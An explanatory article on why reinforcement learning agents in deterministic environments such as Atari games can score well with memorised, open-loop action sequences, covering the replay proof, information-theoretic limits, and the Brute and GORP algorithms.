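# Memorised action sequences in deterministic environments, and why reinforcement learning agents can succeed without learning the state

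## What is an open-loop policy, and what would it mean to learn the state instead?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a warehouse. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An open-loop policy follows a stored list of actions regardless of what the agent observes, while a closed-loop policy chooses each action based on those observations.

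An open-loop policy, which follows a fixed list of actions regardless of what it observes, can be perfect in a deterministic environment, even one as busy as a video game. In such an environment, the same state and action always lead to the same next state and reward. Given a fixed start, the same list of actions therefore produces the same game every time, so a list that once earned the highest possible score will earn it again. This makes much well-known research harder to interpret, because researchers have long tested their agents on games that contain almost no randomness when a computer runs them. An agent that receives rich images and plays superbly may have learned how the game works, or just which button to press at each moment.

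### One game of Pong

In Pong, two paddles at the edges of the screen bat a ball back and forth. A side scores a point when the other misses the ball, and the first to 21 wins. Programs usually play Pong through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The ALE runs dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s home console, using a program that imitates the console's hardware (an emulator).

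Play goes round in a loop. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, the environment provides a state, the agent selects an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In Pong an action is a position of the joystick, with or without the button. The reward is the change in the score: +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost. A full game is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, which in Pong cannot exceed 21. (During training, most algorithms maximise a discounted return instead, in which a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value, with γ a little below 1.)

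The state is everything that determines what happens next: where the ball is, how fast and in which direction it is moving, and where both paddles are. Once the state and the action are known, the earlier history doesn't help predict the future. This is called the Markov property. The observation is what the agent receives, here the picture on the screen. The console's working memory holds 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that those bytes and the joystick input are enough to infer the emulator's next state. The screen has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours, or about 235,000 bits. The observation is therefore about 230 times larger than the state, but a single screen can still be insufficient to determine the state, because a still picture of a ball doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

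### How pixels become actions

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, one of two algorithms that appear often in this literature. DQN learns values. Its input is the last four screens, converted to grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels and stacked so that motion is visible. Layers of small image filters process the stack, and the network outputs one number for each action, Q(s, a), which estimates the discounted return if the agent takes action a now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except for a share of random moves that let it explore. During training, the program stores the last million frames, samples from them at random, and moves each estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the network's own best estimate for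 the next moment. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and settings for all seven of their games. However, *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for one game could not play another well.

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used it to train a network on 49 Atari games. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. A learned value function estimates how much return to expect from each moment. After a stretch of play, PPO computes an advantage for every action, which is roughly how much better or worse things turned out than that estimate. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A clipping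 rule keeps the steps small. With the setting that scored best on the paper's simulated robots, the objective offers no further gain once an action with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable than under the policy that collected the data. PPO then throws those data away and plays again with the new policy. DQN has a long memory and goes on learning from games it played under older policies, a difference that matters below.

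### Three policies in a corridor

A network trained by either algorithm could succeed in quite different ways. At one extreme, it has become an open-loop policy, which chooses each action from the step number alone. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, uses a slightly looser definition, under which the agent may also use the first observation before it commits to a sequence of actions. The two definitions coincide for a game that always opens on the same screen, because that screen gives the agent no information.

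A lookup policy is closed-loop, but it uses the observation only to identify how far a familiar episode has progressed, then takes the action that worked at that point before. Anything on the screen that changes reliably during the episode is enough for this, including a score counter in the corner.

The third possibility is a policy that uses a state representation, meaning internal features that encode the parts of the state that matter and carry over to situations the agent has not met. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car in a city. The representation should encode the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians, but not the colour of the buildings, even though it may be plainly visible. A good representation places two situations close together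 if they call for similar behaviour, even when their pixels look nothing alike.

A toy case makes the contrast concrete. Take a corridor seven cells long and two lanes wide. The agent starts in cell 1 of the upper lane, and an obstacle occupies cell 4 of that lane. The agent can step forward or switch lanes. Every time step costs 1 point, reaching cell 7 in either lane earns 10, and the episode stops after twelve steps at the latest. The best possible play takes six steps forward and one switch, for a return of 3. Three policies achieve it:

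- The open-loop policy plays forward, forward, switch, forward, forward, forward, forward, and then stands idle.
- The lookup policy has stored one action for each cell it passed through in training: switch in cell 3 of the upper lane, go forward in all the others.
- The policy with a state representation switches lanes if the obstacle is directly ahead and otherwise goes forward.

All three policies produce the same seven actions and the same seven pictures. If the first key press fails to register, the open-loop policy switches lanes one cell early, runs out of actions in cell 6 and never reaches the goal. The other two press forward again and finish one step late. If the obstacle is instead moved to cell 6 of the lower lane, the lookup policy still switches lanes in cell 3 and then pushes against the obstacle until time runs out, while the third policy continues straight along the upper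 lane.

| Policy | Return in the original corridor | Return with one lost key press | Return with the obstacle moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 3 | −12 | −12 |
| Lookup | 3 | 2 | −12 |
| State representation | 3 | 2 | 4 |

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) formalises the distinction between the lookup policy and the third policy. It defines a state representation as a function that keeps some of the variables describing a state and drops the rest. A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the representation's next value in every state and for every action. It is π-Markov if they are enough in the states that a particular policy π visits, for the actions π takes there. The π-Markov condition can be far easier to meet. For a policy of standing still, the smallest π-Markov representation is empty, since nothing ever changes.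 A lookup policy can work with a π-Markov representation, whose features are sufficient in on-path states (those on the agent's usual trajectory) but may be useless in off-path states (those outside it).

Handling the moved obstacle requires more than this definition does. If the obstacle stood in cell 4 throughout training, its position was constant, and a representation could omit it and still be Markov for that corridor, even in off-path cells. The position becomes part of the state only if we treat all such corridors as one task. "Learning the state" therefore covers both handling unvisited states of the same environment and handling altered versions of it, and an agent might do the first without being able to do the second.

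Suau and colleagues tested the first demand on trained networks, in a small maze much like this corridor. The observation consists of eight binary digits, seven for the agent's column and one for its row. The shortest route stays in the top row, so an agent that keeps to it can ignore the eighth digit. The researchers then placed a diversion in the middle that forces the agent into the bottom row. PPO's return at first rose in both the ordinary and diverted mazes. As the agent settled on one route, its return fell in the diverted maze but stayed high in the ordinary one. DQN, which learns from a mixture of old and new experiences, continued to perform optimally in both. The two algorithms had therefore learned different things about the ordinary maze, despite scoring the same in it. In a related maze, DQN lost its robustness when the researchers cut its memory from 100,000 experiences to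 10,000. These grid worlds are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strongly the effect shows up in realistic settings.

Checking whether a network responds to the picture is also not enough, because it may respond without needing to. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) analysed a Pong network whose play branched on a minute difference in the ball's position. The network still scored the full 21 points when they removed every branch but one.

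### Why an Atari game repeats itself

The Atari 2600 had no source of entropy, as Machado and colleagues put it, so games could not draw an unpredictable number from the hardware. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) report in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* that programmers commonly used a linear feedback shift register instead. This is a row of bits that moves along one place at a time and feeds a combination of its own bits back in at the end. The output looks haphazard, but it is fully determined by the starting value, or seed, which was stored in the cartridge's read-only memory and was the same for every copy of the game.

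The variation came from the player. Games drew a number from the register once per frame, including on the title screen, so at 60 frames a second, a player who pressed start half a second later began the game thirty numbers further along. Some games also used the player's actions as a source of randomness.

An artificial agent replaces that person. The ALE resets the game to the same initial configuration before each episode, so if the agent always sends its first action on the same frame, the register is always in the same position. Machado and colleagues say that this makes "almost all" of the games deterministic given the agent's actions. The current documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, calls them "entirely deterministic" and warns that an agent can reach state-of-the-art scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring its observations.

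This is still an issue. The ALE package now registers two versions of each game. One adds sticky actions, a form of randomness in which the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one. The other, which the documentation describes as the most popular, adds no such randomness.

On that version of Pong, an open-loop policy, a lookup policy and a policy that tracks the ball could all press the same buttons, produce the same screens and score the same 21 points. What makes an agent learn one of them rather than another?

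## Why is a fixed action sequence enough when nothing is random?

When the starting state is fixed and transitions are deterministic, an agent that ignores the screen can always earn as much return as one that reads it, so return gives an agent no incentive to read the screen. In the four-step proof below, s₁ is the starting state, f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, R(s, a) is the reward, and T is the number of steps in an episode.

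### Replaying the best episode

1. Let any policy play one episode. It may use the current picture, the whole history or private coin tosses. Record the actions, the states and the return G.
2. Start again and play the recorded actions without looking. The first state is s₁ once more. If the state at step t is the same sₜ as before, the recorded action aₜ brings the same reward, R(sₜ, aₜ), and leads to the same next state, f(sₜ, aₜ). So the states agree at step 2, therefore at step 3, and so on to the end. The return is again G.
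3. A policy without private coin tosses plays the same episode every time, so the recorded list earns exactly what the policy earns. A policy that tosses coins produces different lists on different occasions, and its expected return is a weighted average of what those lists earn. An average can't exceed its largest member, so at least one of the lists earns as much as the policy or more.
4. Now take the best policy of any kind. By step 3, some list does at least as well. No list does better, because playing a list is itself a policy. The best list and the best policy therefore earn the same.

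This argument doesn't depend on what the agent observes. The screen could hold 235,000 bits, be blank, or flicker at random. If only the picture is noisy and the underlying state changes deterministically, a policy that reacts to the noise is a randomised policy, which step 3 covers.

Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* that when the state evolves deterministically, the actions alone fix the trajectory, so the best fixed (open-loop) action sequence is a sufficient benchmark for judging a learning algorithm. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024) use the same property in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, where their algorithms deliberately learn a fixed sequence. In simulation, such a sequence swings a pendulum upright without feedback,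 provided nothing disturbs it.

Both conditions matter. If the game can open in several ways, the agent needs one list for each opening and must look at the first picture to choose between them. If chance affects the game after the start, step 2 fails, because the same action in the same state may lead to different states.

### What a coin flip changes

Suppose a game shows the result of a fair coin flip at each of T steps, and the agent earns 1 point each time it presses the matching button. A closed-loop policy that copies the screen earns T points. An open-loop policy fixes its presses in advance, so each one matches with probability 1/2 and the expected return is T/2, whatever the sequence. With 50 steps, the closed-loop policy earns 50 points and the open-loop policy averages 25. The chance that a given fixed sequence scores all 50 is about one in 10¹⁵.

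The value of feedback is the best expected return of any policy minus the best expected return of an open-loop policy. It is never negative, because the first term already includes open-loop policies. The proof above shows that it is zero when the start is fixed and nothing is random. In the coin game it is T/2. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, always choosing heads earns an expected 0.9T, and the value of feedback falls to 0.1T.

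Now suppose the flips come from an Atari-style shift register that restarts from the same value in every episode. The flips are then the same each time, however random they look, so a fixed list of actions that copies them earns T, and the value of feedback is again zero.

In the coin game, the agent reacts to each flip separately. More often, one observation affects every later choice. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives the example of a short route on which an obstacle blocks either the left or the right passage, and a longer route that is safe. An open-loop planner can compare "enter, then left" with "enter, then right", either of which may run into the obstacle. It can't represent the plan of entering and then taking whichever passage is open, so it may choose the longer route.

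Randomness makes a fixed list of actions inadequate only if it affects which action is best and the agent can find out in time to act on it. If the coin game hides the coin, or gives the same reward for either button, the flips are still random but feedback doesn't help. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* that only a closed-loop policy can solve stochastic environments. This is fair as a description of the usual case but too strong as a general rule.

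Maynard-Zhang and colleagues show that the second requirement can matter a great deal. In the standard textbook problem of controlling a noisy linear system, the sensor works equally well whatever the controller does, and they prove that the value of feedback grows in proportion to T in every non-degenerate case. They then make the sensor's signal proportional to the action, so a small action yields mostly noise. If the sensor provides little enough information, no policy beats the best open-loop sequence by more than a constant, however long the episode lasts. In an intermediate range, feedback is worth an amount proportional to T, but a controller that estimates the state and then acts as if the estimate were true gains only a constant part of it. To get the rest, it would have to occasionally act just to learn the state.

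For trained systems, this value can be roughly measured by comparing an agent that has feedback with one that doesn't. *ActionCodec2* (2026), a paper on controlling robots with short blocks of actions, does this in simulation. One version received the robot's state only at the start of each block, while the other received measurements after every action. Both were trained with PPO. With random masses and friction, the version with feedback after every action succeeded in 79.0% of tasks and the other in 64.7%. When the objects moved along random paths, the version with feedback had a grasping success rate of 46.2%, compared with 27.6% for the other. Because the weaker version still received the state at the start of each block, a sequence fixed for the whole episode would presumably have done worse.

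Such gaps are between two trained policies, but the guarantee that feedback never hurts applies only to the best policy of each kind. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports the opposite order among policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Those that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely on its tasks, while those that committed to 25 actions at a time did far better. One proposed explanation is that errors build up faster when an agent makes more separate choices, but this doesn't explain why a closed-loop policy working from randomly delayed observations also did well. An open-loop agent can therefore outscore a closed-loop one because the closed-loop agent learned badly, even in an environment where feedback is useful.

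### The value of feedback in bits

Information theory puts a limit on what an observation can contribute. It measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible states and p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin whose result you already know has an entropy of 0. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

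ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

Here X is the state before the controller acts and C is the action it selects. ΔH_closed is the drop in the state's entropy that a controller with feedback can achieve, and ΔH_open is the largest drop that any fixed action can achieve. I(X; C) is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit the controller gathers about the state can therefore reduce uncertainty about the system's final state by at most one extra bit.

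After a controller makes an observation, it is in effect an open-loop controller facing a narrower range of possibilities. The observation removes I(X; C) bits of uncertainty on average, and the action that follows can remove at most ΔH_open more.

Touchette and Lloyd's running example is the coin game in another form. The system is a single bit, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it, with the aim of ending at 0. If the controller can't see the bit, neither choice reduces the uncertainty of a fair bit, so ΔH_open is zero. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit exactly when it is 1, and the entropy falls from one bit to zero. Their longer treatment, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, adds a sensor that errs with probability e, so the bit ends at 0 with probability 1 − e.

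A sensor that errs 10% of the time supplies 0.53 bits per flip and earns 0.9T points in the coin game, so about half of the information gives four fifths of the possible gain over T/2. The bound limits entropy, but low entropy doesn't guarantee reward. If the sensor is always wrong, a controller that trusts it ends at 1 every time, with no uncertainty left and no points. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to a broader class of costs. The original bound also covers only a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions an analogous result for repeated feedback in physical systems.

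None of these refinements makes a difference in a deterministic game with a fixed start. Anyone who knows the game and the actions so far can work out the current state, so its entropy is zero before the agent looks at the picture. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so I(X; C) is also zero, even though the picture may contain hundreds of thousands of bits.

### What it costs to store the answer

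A list that works could still be useless to a neural network if it took too much room. It takes very little. Choosing one of A actions takes log₂ A bits, so a list of T actions takes T log₂ A bits, and separate lists for K different starts take

K × T × log₂ A bits.

A list of 50 actions, each chosen from 3 options, takes about 79 bits to store, less than ten letters of plain text. Each starting state needs its own list, so storage grows in proportion to the number of starts. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, note that the Atari games on which researchers evaluated DQN and several later systems were deterministic after the first state, which was one of only 30. Thirty lists of the size above would take about 2,400 bits. Lists for 10,000 separately generated levels would take about 790,000 bits, or 99 kilobytes.

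A single DQN observation consists of four stacked 84 by 84 pixel images, which take about 226,000 bits at one byte per pixel. The network is larger than that. The 2013 version has 16 filters in its first layer, 32 in its second and 256 units in the layer after that, which gives about 680,000 adjustable weights for a game with three actions.

| Item | Size in bits | Relative to one observation |
|---|---|---|
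| One list of 50 actions | 79 | 1/2,800 |
| Lists for 30 starts | 2,400 | 1/95 |
| One stacked observation | 226,000 | 1 |
| Lists for 10,000 levels | 790,000 | 3.5 |
| Weights of the 2013 DQN, at 32 bits each | 21.7 million | 96 |

Training can't use every bit of every weight as storage, but at one usable bit per weight, a network of this size could still store the action lists for about 8,500 levels. The lists for longer games are also small. Five minutes of play at 15 decisions a second, with all 18 joystick actions available, takes about 19,000 bits to store, a twelfth the size of one observation.

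The formula also overstates what is required, because it treats every sequence as equally likely. Real sequences tend to have patterns, such as long runs of the same action. *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) tested how well agents could perform simulated control tasks by relying on such patterns. The agents used observations to choose their first 15 actions. A model of action sequences then produced the rest of the episode from the previous actions alone. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, generally did best, and it did better when the agent had observations for more steps at the start.

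This shows only that a network has room to store lists of actions. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks trained on thousands of levels actually store something like them.

### Why rich images are no obstacle

An agent can memorise its way through a game even with images this large, because it needs the right action only for the observations it meets. There are 2 to the power of 226,000 possible stacked observations, far too many for a table to hold an action for each, but a trajectory of 50 steps passes through at most 50 of them. Eberhard and colleagues make the same point about control in general. A closed-loop solution requires an action for every state of the system, while an open-loop solution requires one only for every time step. The number of actions an open-loop solution needs therefore doesn't grow when the state or the image gets richer.

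Detailed images help a lookup policy, which matches each familiar moment to a stored action, because moments that require different actions must look different. In a game with a nearly empty screen, two such moments may look identical, leaving the policy no basis for choosing between their actions. A detailed screen with moving objects, a score and perhaps a timer rarely shows the same stack of four pictures twice in one game, so almost every stack can be matched to its own action.

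The keys can be tiny. Suppose a network reduced each observation to an arbitrary 20-bit code. Fifty different observations form 1,225 pairs, and each pair has about a one-in-a-million chance of sharing a code, so the probability that all 50 codes differ is about 99.9%. Storing the 50 codes with their actions takes about 1,080 bits, less than half a percent of the size of one observation. The code could depend on a few scattered pixels that have nothing to do with the ball or the paddles.

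The limit of 50 observations applies to an agent that has settled on one way of playing. During training, DQN and PPO both act partly at random, so they stray from the usual path and see other observations. This exploration supplies some of the variety that the environment lacks, but the agent strays less often as it becomes more certain of its actions.

### What it costs to find it

The real expense lies in discovering which list is best. Laidlaw and colleagues measure it as the number of time steps an algorithm needs before it has at least an even chance of returning an optimal policy. With A actions and T steps there are Aᵀ possible lists, and in the worst case the cost is about

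T × Aᵀ / 2 time steps.

A crude algorithm achieves this by shuffling all the lists, playing the first half of them once each and keeping the one with the highest return. The chance that the first half contains an optimal list is at least 1/2, and every trial takes T steps. One trial per list is enough only because the environment is deterministic, so a list gets the same score every time. With randomness, a high score might be luck. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) describes how this misleads algorithms that estimate the value of whole blocks of actions. If an unlikely accident once opened a shortcut to the reward, the estimate doesn't separate that accident from reliably good play, so the algorithm wrongly favours the shortcut.

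No algorithm can do much better in every environment. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this with a game in which each sequence of actions leads to its own state, and only one complete sequence gives a reward, which is 1 point on the last step. A failed attempt rules out only that sequence, so the agent has to try about half of the sequences before its chance of success reaches one half.

Observations can make the search for a good action sequence much shorter, even though they add nothing to the finished policy. In the corridor from the previous section, with two actions and up to twelve steps, trying half of all the sequences takes about 24,600 steps. But many of those sequences pass through the same cells, and an agent that recognises a cell needn't explore everything beyond it again. Laidlaw and colleagues cite an algorithm, R-MAX, that in deterministic environments needs at most as many steps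 as the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps per episode. For the corridor's 13 open cells, that is 312. Recognising states doesn't help in the worst-case game, because no two sequences lead to the same state.

Eberhard and colleagues use observations in a similar way. They improve a sequence gradually by making small changes to its actions and estimating which changes raise the return. If they used only the final scores, the number of trial episodes needed would grow with the length of the sequence. Because they also record the states along the way, they can expect a useful estimate from a number of trials that depends on how many variables describe the state and the action, not on the sequence's length. The controller still executes the finished sequence without observing the state, so an agent can depend on observations throughout training and end up with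 a policy that doesn't use them.

Agents can learn Atari games in far fewer steps than the worst-case formula gives. Laidlaw and colleagues consider the first 50 time steps of Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a busy road, with three actions. The formula gives 50 × 3⁵⁰ / 2, or roughly 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN each solved the task in fewer than 1.5 million. Across the deterministic environments that PPO solved, out of the 155 in the researchers' collection, the worst-case figure typically differed from the number of steps PPO needed by a factor of about 70 billion. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a measure called the effective horizon to account for the difference. The worst-case theorem can't account for it because it depends only on the number of actions and the length of the episode, and ignores where the rewards lie.

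## How well do algorithms score that ignore the observation?

Some algorithms that ignore the observation score as well as neural networks on standard benchmarks, although they seldom match the best networks. In a deterministic version of Space Invaders, a search over lists of joystick actions scored about twice as high as DQN. In simulated walking, a few sine waves came close to PPO. The proof in the previous section shows that a good list exists when nothing is random, but not that a search will find it in reasonable time. The algorithms below differ mainly in how they search.

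### The Brute: improving on the best game so far

Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which some of them had designed to exploit the determinism of the ALE. It records everything it has tried in a history tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is the history of actions so far, with the screens and rewards that followed them. The screens never influence the choice of action, since the earlier actions alone determine what the screens show. The Brute also doesn't compare screens between branches, so if two routes lead to the same position, it stores and explores them separately.

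For each action a that it has tried after a history h, the Brute stores a value:

q̂(h, a) = r + max q̂(h′, b).

Here r is the reward the action earned, h′ is the history one step longer, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions b. Untried actions have a value of minus infinity. After each episode, the Brute updates only the values along the path it just played, from the last node back to the root.

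In a three-step game with two buttons, left and right, the Brute might press left, left, right in the first episode and earn 0, 2 and 0 points. Working backwards, it gives the last press a value of 0 and the first two a value of 2. In the next episode, it presses left, right, right and earns 0, 0 and 5 points. The last two presses get a value of 5, and the value of the opening left press rises to 5, the larger of its two results. From then on, the Brute plays left, right, right unless it is exploring.

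Each value is a lower bound on what the best play could earn from that point. The Brute has found a continuation that earns this much and can repeat it, but it may have missed a better one. It needs to try each action only once after each history, because a second try would give the same reward and screen. In a game with randomness, it would need many tries, and its chance of repeating a particular history would shrink exponentially with the history's length.

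Machado and colleagues developed the Brute independently but note its similarity to the trajectory trees that Kearns and colleagues described in 1999. Like the Brute, a trajectory tree branches on actions and records what follows each one. A single tree is exact in the ALE because the environment is deterministic. If chance affects the outcomes, each tree records only one sample of them, so a planner has to average over several trees.

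The Brute explores very little. At a node it has visited n times, it presses a random button with probability 0.005 / log(n + 2) and otherwise repeats the best path it knows. Once it leaves the known part of the tree, every action has the same value, minus infinity, so it plays at random until the game ends. In effect, it replays its best game, makes one change, and checks whether random play from there scores higher. Machado and colleagues argue that this narrow search suits most Atari games because the general aim matters more than any single button press.

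The Brute trained for 50 million frames on each of five games. It chose one of 18 joystick actions every five frames, so it made 10 million decisions per game. The comparison algorithms were DQN and Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST, which estimates values from hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

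| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) + Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 2,098 | 4,687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,340 | 1,397 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.1 | 32.2 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN in two games and lost to it in three. Its most striking failure was in Freeway, where scoring a point requires getting the chicken all the way across the road. A chicken that moves up and down at random rarely gets there, so the Brute probably had few successes to build on. Once DQN learns that moving up is good, it can apply that anywhere on the road, whereas the Brute has to discover each button press separately.

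The table slightly understates the best score the Brute had found, because it gives an average that includes episodes in which the Brute explored. The best action sequence in the Brute's tree must have scored at least that average.

According to Machado and colleagues, Bellemare and colleagues had reported a far more favourable result in 2015, with the Brute outperforming the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games. Their evaluation used a different protocol, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. Both results depend on determinism, and the Brute's scores fall sharply when the environment uses sticky actions.

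The replay argument in the previous section shows that some list of actions scores at least DQN's 4,687 points in Beam Rider, but the Brute didn't find one in 10 million decisions. The same argument applies to Seaquest and Freeway, so the Brute's losses in these three games don't show that they require an agent to look at the screen.

### GORP: testing each action with random play

Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, builds its list one action at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues introduced it to explain why PPO and DQN learn so much faster than the worst-case formula predicts. In its simplest form it works as follows:

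1. At the start of the game, try each action in turn, and after it press random buttons until the episode ends. Do this m times for each action.
2. Average the returns, and make the action with the highest average the first entry in the list.
3. Replay the list so far, test every action for the next step in the same way, and add the best one. Continue until the list has T actions.

GORP can also look further ahead by testing every sequence of k actions, each followed by random play. It still adds only the first action of the best sequence to its list.

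The cost follows from the procedure. There are T rounds, Aᵏ sequences to test in each, m episodes for each sequence and up to T steps in each episode, which gives T² × Aᵏ × m steps. Since m equals A to the power of log_A m, we can write the total as

T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A m.

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal list of actions. The exponent in the worst-case formula, T × Aᵀ / 2, is the full length of the game. If H is much smaller than T, the search is much shorter.

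A three-step game with two buttons, one of which is right at each step, is small enough to work out by hand. In the first version, every right press earns 1 point, and a wrong press rules out any further points. A right first press followed by random play earns 1 point for certain, a second point with probability 1/2 and a third with probability 1/4, or 1.75 on average. A wrong first press earns nothing. One trial of each button is therefore enough to identify the right one, and the same is true at steps 2 and 3. With k = 1 and m = 1, the effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 1 = 1, and the search takes 3² × 2 = 18 steps.

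In the second version, only three right presses in a row earn a point. After a right first press, random play completes the sequence with probability 1/4, so both buttons often score zero after one trial each. If GORP breaks ties at random, it chooses correctly with probability 5/8 at the first step, 3/4 at the second and 1 at the third, which gives an overall chance of 15/32, just under half. Two trials per button raise that chance to about 63%, so the effective horizon is 1 + log₂ 2 = 2 and the number of steps needed doubles to 36. Looking two steps ahead with a single trial gives the same horizon.

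The difference is much larger in longer games. In a 20-step game, the first version still has an effective horizon of 1 and takes 800 steps to solve. In the second version, the effective horizon grows roughly in proportion to the length of the game, and no algorithm can guarantee an even chance of solving it in fewer than about 10 million steps. The difference depends on whether partial success earns points, even if they come later. If the first version held back all its points until the end, GORP would do equally well, because random play would still reach the end and collect them.

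For the first 50 steps of Freeway, Laidlaw and colleagues calculate an effective horizon of at most 10.2. GORP would therefore need at most about 180 million steps, which is far below the worst-case figure but still over 100 times what PPO and DQN needed.

### How often random play points the right way

With k = 1, GORP succeeds only if the best action to take before playing randomly is also the best action to take before playing perfectly. This condition can easily fail, for example when one action gives 0.75 points immediately and another leads to 1 point after a long series of correct actions. Random play almost never completes the series, so GORP chooses the 0.75 points. In the worst case, it would have to look ahead to the end of the game to avoid such mistakes.

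Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE to see how often the condition holds. It contains 155 deterministic tasks, of which 67 come from Atari games, 55 from Procgen (games with computer-generated levels) and 33 from MiniGrid (simple grid worlds). A program tried every action in every reachable state of each task, up to a limit of 100 million states. The researchers could then calculate the exact value of every action under both random and perfect play. They also trained PPO on each task for up to 5 million steps.

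| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Best action before random play is always optimal | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| It is not always optimal | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

The condition holds in 104 of the 155 tasks. PPO solved 77% of those tasks and 29% of the others. GORP found an optimal list of actions in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the 155 tasks, even though DQN eventually solved 117 tasks, compared with 95 for PPO.

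BRIDGE is skewed towards short, simple tasks, because the researchers had to cut games off before the number of states became unmanageable. Episodes last between 10 and 200 steps. In most of the Atari tasks the agent acts only twice a second, so ten steps cover five seconds of play. The researchers left out games that had too many states even at that length.

The researchers therefore also ran GORP on full-length, deterministic versions of the seven Atari games from the original DQN paper. Episodes could last up to 30 minutes but ended if the agent lost a life, and each algorithm trained for 50 million steps. GORP, which ignores the screen, beat both PPO and DQN in two games, beat one of them in three more, and lost to both in the other two. The researchers tuned m separately for each game, which gave GORP some advantage over PPO and DQN, whose settings were the same for every game.

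On BRIDGE, the number of steps GORP needed also tracked the number PPO needed, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that the tasks had the same order of difficulty for both algorithms. The correlation between DQN and PPO was 0.77. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that, at least on these tasks, modern algorithms seem to do little more than act greedily on the values of random play.

That is a reasonable description of which tasks are easy, but it doesn't tell us what the networks learned, and the results on Pong suggest that it wasn't a memorised list of actions. On the first 15 seconds of Pong, GORP needed more than 80 million steps to find an optimal list, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learned once how to hit the ball and reused the skill in every rally, which GORP can't do because it learns each time step from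 scratch. They acknowledge that the effective horizon doesn't account for generalisation between similar states. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but a gap of at least 160-fold would be hard to explain if the networks had also learned each time step separately.

GORP relies on a fixed list of actions being able to solve the task, and on random play revealing which actions are good. Laidlaw and colleagues separated these two conditions in later work on stochastic environments by adding sticky actions to all 155 tasks, so that each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. GORP no longer works there because it can't return to the same state to test another action. Their replacement, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict from the current state how much random play will earn after each action. In the simplest case, it then takes the action with the highest prediction.

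SQIRL found an optimal policy in 85% of the cases where both PPO and DQN did, and in none of the cases where both failed. In more than half of the sticky-action tasks, choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random came within 5% of the optimal return. So although determinism lets GORP store its solution as a fixed list of actions, many of these tasks would be easy to solve without it.

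### Walking with sine waves

Atari lists can be arbitrary, but a list of movements for walking is likely to be repetitive. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, exploited this on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Each joint follows its own wave:

q(t) = a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b.

Here q(t) is the desired position of the joint at time t, a is the size of the swing, b is its centre, and φ shifts the joint's rhythm relative to the other joints'. The angle θ increases at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. All joints share these two speeds. The formula doesn't depend on the robot's state, so a computer could calculate the entire sequence before the robot moves.

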